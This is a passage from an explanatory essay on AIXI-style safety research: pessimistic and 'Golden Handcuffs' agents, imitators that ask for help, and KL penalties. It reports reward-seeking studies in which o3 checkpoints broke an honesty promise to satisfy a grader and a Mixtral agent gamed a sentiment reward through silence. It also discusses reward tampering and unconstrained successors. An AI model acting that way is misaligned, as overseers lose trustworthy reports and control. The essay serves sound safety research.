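A pessimist learns little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. With β = 0.95 in the example, its worst-case value is 0.7. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.9 and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1. It also defers whenever the best worst-case value it can achieve is 0.

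Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's performance at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

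### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns events, which can be any set of histories that end in an action. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The designers don't have to define such an event. They need only an upper limit on the computing time and memory it would take to recognize it. For any event E within that limit,

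P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world-model μ, and c is a positive constant that depends on the event. This probability approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

The proof uses a "doom" model, which agrees with the true model until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Before E happens, no data can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. If β is high enough, the doom model remains among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same device, but here it is useful because the mentor can show the agent that an unfamiliar action does not lead to hell.

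The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and the doom model with a thousandth of that. A 99% guarantee then requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which would raise the weight of the true model. Even if that weight rose almost to 1, β would have to be 0.99999.

Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering at a much lower β. In the earlier box and camera example, a pessimist that considers both models values tampering at 0, its value under the box model, and does the intended task instead. It doesn't test the models either, because if the box model is true, a test would only lose it a step's reward. This works only while the box model has enough weight for the pessimist to consider it. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about operators and a keyboard, but offer it as motivation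 rather than proof.

The theorem covers only what an action causes immediately. Cohen points out in the post that "an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, but recognizing it may take more computing than recognizing E. He also questions how useful the agent would be if β were high enough for people to trust it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that a method that uses no information about human values might not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI.

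Cohen and Hutter argue that a 99% pessimistic agent could be useful by exploiting patterns that people overlook even though, given what they have seen, the patterns are 99% likely to be real. They hesitantly suggest that people overlook such patterns "very often". This seems plausible for β = 0.99, but if safety requires β = 0.9999999, the argument gives little reason to expect the agent to be useful, because far fewer patterns are that certain.

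### An imitator that asks for help

If the agent doesn't have to outperform its mentor, designers can do without reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of likely models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. If one model gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. With suitable settings, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, and again nobody has to define these events. The proof assumes that the imitator's models include the true model of the demonstrator. Designers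 must also estimate that model's prior weight and set a threshold well below it.

In a test set in a simulated travel agency, the imitator learned to pass on the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients. About 12,000 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking, which can't exceed the expected number of questions. With equal starting weights for all half-million models, that limit was about 10^50 for this simulation.

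### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026 Ebtekar and Cohen proposed an agent called Golden Handcuffs, which is cautious without using a worst-case rule. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. Like AIXI, it maximizes expected reward. When the best value it can predict is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action. Mentors also sometimes take over to explore.

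A simple new event lowers the predicted value because of programs like the doom model. For any world-model that has predicted well so far, a slightly longer program can run that model, check the history for an event E, and predict −L forever once E happens. If E has never happened, the longer program has been just as accurate as the original model.

The weight of such programs depends on how easy it is to single out the present moment. Stopping complexity measures this as the length of the shortest program that reads the history so far and halts exactly at its end. One such program is "Halt the first time E happens." So if a short program can recognize E, stopping complexity is low just after E first happens, and the agent gives more probability to −L.

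Suppose this probability is one in a million and L is two million. Even if the agent would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is just below −1, and a mentor takes over. The agent applies the same calculation to actions it is only considering, so it avoids those that would make a simple event happen for the first time.

If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, the guarantee holds when

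L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event or the history. The agent's own policy then never causes E before a mentor has caused it. This also protects against a complicated catastrophe, if the agent could cause it only by first making something simpler happen that had never happened before.

The agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with its best mentor, is of order T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, for arbitrarily small positive ε. Ignoring ε and constant factors, the regret is 10,000 after a million steps, or 0.01 per step, and a million after a billion steps, or 0.001 per step.

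This improves on the 2020 agent. The earlier performance result applied only in the limit and compared the agent with a single mentor, while the new one gives a rate and compares the agent with the best of several mentors. The earlier safety guarantee could fail with some probability, and it required a β that depended on the prior weight of the true environment. The new guarantee has no such chance of failure and holds whatever the true environment is. It also covers events that take a long time to recognize, if their description is short.

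### What the caution costs

A large L makes the agent defer more often. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w(μ))

where γ is the discount factor. The number is finite because −L never arrives. Each time the agent gives −L some probability and receives an ordinary reward instead, the models that predicted −L lose weight.

Suppose K(E) + C is 20 bits, so that L is about a million. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^−100 on the true environment, the upper bound is about 7 billion steps, or 230 years at one step per second. The real number could be far smaller, as it was for the imitator. But 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and each additional bit doubles both L and the bound. The designers say that only experiments can show whether some setting of L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

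The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. Even reaching step 1,000,000 is a simple event that has never happened before, so if L is large enough, a mentor takes over at that step for no useful reason. More seriously, the agent can't achieve anything that is easy to recognize but beyond all the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe.

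That makes safety depend more on the mentors, who already have to be safe for the guarantee to be useful. A mentor may also have to take over partway through something it would never have started. The designers acknowledge that researchers still need to study whether mentors can avoid causing harm in such situations.

An agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The guarantee would prevent this if a short enough program could recognize when a successor is being built and no mentor had ever built one. The designers don't rely on that and list safeguards against unsafe successors as future work.

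Finally, no computer can run the agent. Designers could limit the protection to events that a program can recognize quickly, as in 2020, but the algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope for a practical version because recent research suggests that neural networks succeed by approximating the same kind of prediction, which gives shorter programs more weight. If so, developers might be able to build the handcuffs with existing training methods.

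## Do the results hold for trained neural networks?

A theorem about AIXI applies to a trained network only if the network resembles AIXI in the ways the proof relies on. The network would have to predict roughly as AIXI's prior does and pursue reward. Any safety feature would also have to keep working when engineers can only approximate it. A network could meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, it could be an excellent general predictor that doesn't pursue reward.

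### Do networks favor short programs?

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that a learner can never work out what to expect next from data alone. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess 0 because "leave the number unchanged" is a simple rule, but a cubic formula that also fits the examples gives 9. Experience with earlier rules doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to extrapolate from that experience too.

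So every learner needs some initial preference, and AIXI's is for short programs. If a rival predictor has a weight of 2^(−n) in AIXI's mixture, the mixture's total prediction loss is guaranteed to be at most n bits more than the rival's, however long the data. This guarantee can be weak when the rival draws on specialized knowledge, because n can then be very large. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let programs look up whatever information the learner already has, such as a copy of the web. A program that uses the text of *Hamlet* then needs only a pointer to it. They prove that a rival can do much better than this version only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

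The evidence that trained neural networks resemble an ideal learner is preliminary. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random setting that fits the data is more likely to compute a simple function. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them, and nobody has shown that the preference extends to all short programs. Other researchers trained networks on the output of random programs, and the networks learned to approximate universal prediction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training sequences can't fully explain this success, because they don't determine how the networks behave on unseen sequences. The networks must have had a helpful preference before training.

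Even if this is right, a rough approximation may not be good enough for safety. An extra loss of 50 bits is undetectable when spread over a trillion words of text, but it corresponds to a factor of about 10^15 in the weight of a hypothesis. The pessimistic agent is safe only if its models that predict disaster keep enough weight. A network could give such models far too little weight and still predict well until the disaster, so its training loss would not reveal the problem.

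Many of the theorems also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. A network can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the network itself and other equally complex systems. Golden Handcuffs proves its safety guarantee without this assumption, but still needs it to prove a limit on how often the agent defers.

Another difficulty is that a pessimistic agent has to compare its world-models, and a trained network has no list of them. A pretrained language model gives explicit probabilities for the next word, but reinforcement learning turns it into a policy that chooses actions without showing separate predictions or plans. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, accepts that the AIXI model may assume more access to an agent's internals than engineers have.

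### Do trained agents pursue reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. When a network receives a reward, the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the computations that led to the reward more likely. The network doesn't have to represent reward or pursue it. In one experiment, an agent earned reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

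Some algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs require the agent to keep trying every option. Turner argues that a capable agent may decline to try some options. A person who expects a drug to be addictive can refuse the first dose. Similarly, an agent that cares about tidying a room could avoid the button that controls its reward, and training would then never reinforce pressing it.

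Critics therefore often complain that AIXI leaves out inner alignment, the problem of whether training gives an agent the goal its designers intended. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so AIXI can't acquire the wrong one. If the main danger is that a network will end up with an unintended goal, theorems about perfect reward maximizers may not cover it.

Wyeth replied in 2026 that AIXI has a similar problem. It must learn where its reward comes from, and if its prior gives too much weight to a bad world-model, it could adopt a deranged theory and never test it. He also expects training to become more like AIXI's situation as developers give agents longer tasks, update them while they work and perhaps show them their rewards directly. He doubts that a system that generalizes well would suddenly change its goal when, say, the calendar year changes, because one might expect the same change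 to break its abilities too. Cohen likewise doesn't expect inner misalignment in highly advanced agents, though he says researchers first described the problem within the AIXI framework. Wyeth is less sure, because he thinks a system might stop pursuing reward once it leaves training or after it reflects on what it is.

The comparison between goals and abilities seems weak. Training corrects a loss of ability because it lowers reward, but it can't correct a goal that has so far led to exactly the actions a reward-seeker would take. This is the same problem as the box and the camera, but with two goals instead of two world-models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that training could favor equally, and adds that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

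Researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should follow the leaders in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. The researchers used training instead of putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize a test.

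They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

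Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices changed comparatively little over training when the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues used versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points for these versions and 33 for the unmodified model.

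These results support Wyeth's expectation that more reinforcement learning can make agents more like AIXI. They also fit a moderate reading of Turner, that training may or may not produce reward-seeking, since the early checkpoint showed so little of it. The test can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. That difference matters for the AIXI theorems, because the second kind of model would stop seeking reward once graders could no longer affect it.

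The effect isn't universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but the effect did not appear.

Several groups are now trying to predict when it will. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with success. As a simplified example, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, the others earn 0.6, and training makes each kind more common in proportion to its reward. After one round, the share rises from 10% to about 14%. If the model never thinks about its grader, the share stays at zero, no matter how much reward such thinking would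 earn. The experiments confirmed that a trait cannot spread if no action displays it, even if the trait is correlated with reward. This is close to Turner's point about the untried drug.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader scores well in many environments. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes dominant if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first. If real training works this way, AIXI is a better model of an agent trained on thousands of different tasks than of one trained on a single game.

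### When a safeguard is only approximated

Developers already use one safeguard that theorists can analyze in the ideal case. When they train a language model to earn reward, they often penalize it for straying from a base model that only imitates human text. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the new model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the new model's actions. If the base model gives a reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the new model always chooses it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

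The base model only predicts what humans do, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty can then fail, even if the predictions come from ideal Bayesian inference over all programs. If the base model were instead a trusted human's true policy, the penalty would be reassuring, because it would be infinite for anything the human would never do.

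The difficulty is that a careful imitator doesn't know what the human would do in a new situation, so it can't rule much out. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, h the history so far, U the agent's utility function, and v any value below the best the agent could achieve. Some policy π then achieves more than v, while its total divergence from the imitator ξ over the rest of its life satisfies

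KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits

Here d is a small constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The last term covers a number that determines when the search stops, and we can choose v to make that number simple. If U is the sum of rewards, K(U) is also small.

The proof uses the same construction as the doom model. For every program that predicts the humans' actions, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the humans will start maximizing U. Data from before E can't distinguish the two. If the extra code takes 40 bits, the imitator puts at least 2^(−40) of its weight on programs that predict the humans are about to become reward maximizers. An agent that behaves this way therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 40 bits, whether it runs for a thousand steps or a billion. It can also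 imitate the humans faithfully until a simple new event occurs, which leaves all of the permitted divergence available at that point.

More human data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex, but this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car developers, who keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

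They then looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The network's design limited the agent's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

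With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence reliably produced reward. The teacher used much of its allowance at the start. Once the silence was established, the base model predicted more of it, so continuing used almost none of the allowance. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it did the same only part of the time.

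When the researchers doubled the episode length but kept the total allowance fixed, empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. A limit that looks strict per token can therefore still allow a permanent change in behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

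A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent diverged further from the humans than from the model of them, as the theory predicts.

The experiment does not test one step of the argument, that policies earning nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal. Silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns, and it just happened to score well with this classifier. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event or anything dangerous. Mixtral dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with a recent one.

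In theory, the imitator that asks for help would fix the penalty. It never gives an action more probability than the true human policy does, as long as that policy stays among the models it considers. The penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as large as the penalty for departing from the human policy. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. Myopia has been easier to apply to trained networks, at least in MONA's small tests.

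### Is AIXI a model of the right problem?

Some critics object to the framework itself because AIXI acts on its world from outside, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that other parts of the world can damage, copy or alter. AIXI also can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and it isn't. In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, a version of the theory in which agents predict their own actions along with their percepts and so treat themselves as part of the universe. This lets an agent reason about others that run similar algorithms.

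Wyeth also thinks the objection matters less than it once seemed to. Much of the worry about embedded agents was about a machine that rewrites its own code and must prove that its successor is trustworthy. So far, AI has contributed to its own improvement mainly by speeding up ordinary software engineering. That answers the worry about self-rewriting, but embeddedness still matters for reward tampering if an agent can tamper with its own hardware.

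Another critic, responding to the launch of the research organization AIXI Labs in 2026, argued that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI treats reward as the quantity to maximize, whereas developers use it to signal the behavior they want, so an agent that takes control of the signal has failed to interpret it. Developers now usually pretrain a model on human text and then reinforce behavior in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. The critic thinks this method lasts because it conveys intentions reasonably well, and that developers will move to longer tasks only if they can still convey their intentions. People, too, know that their eyes and ears could deceive them, yet they learn what others want.

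Wyeth's forecast of longer tasks and continual updates is a partial reply, but it doesn't show that developers would accept agents that ignore their intentions. The o3 results are harder for the critic to answer, because late checkpoints followed the grader over the developers without any AIXI-like lifetime of reward. But breaking a promise to score well with a grader is much less extreme than taking control of the grader, and the critic could reasonably ask for evidence of the intermediate steps.

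AIXI Labs is trying to supply some of it. Its central researchers are Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, who co-designed Golden Handcuffs, and its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The lab wants to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and to turn safety arguments about AIXI variants, especially Cohen's cautious agents, into working safeguards for language-model agents. It doesn't plan to make language models more like AIXI.

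The organization's founders believe that agents which learn continually over long horizons approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but they say this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and they are unsure how closely such agents would approach it. They think practical safeguards are likely to succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. They also acknowledge that even with a perfect theory of how networks generalize, developers would still have to choose which generalization they want.
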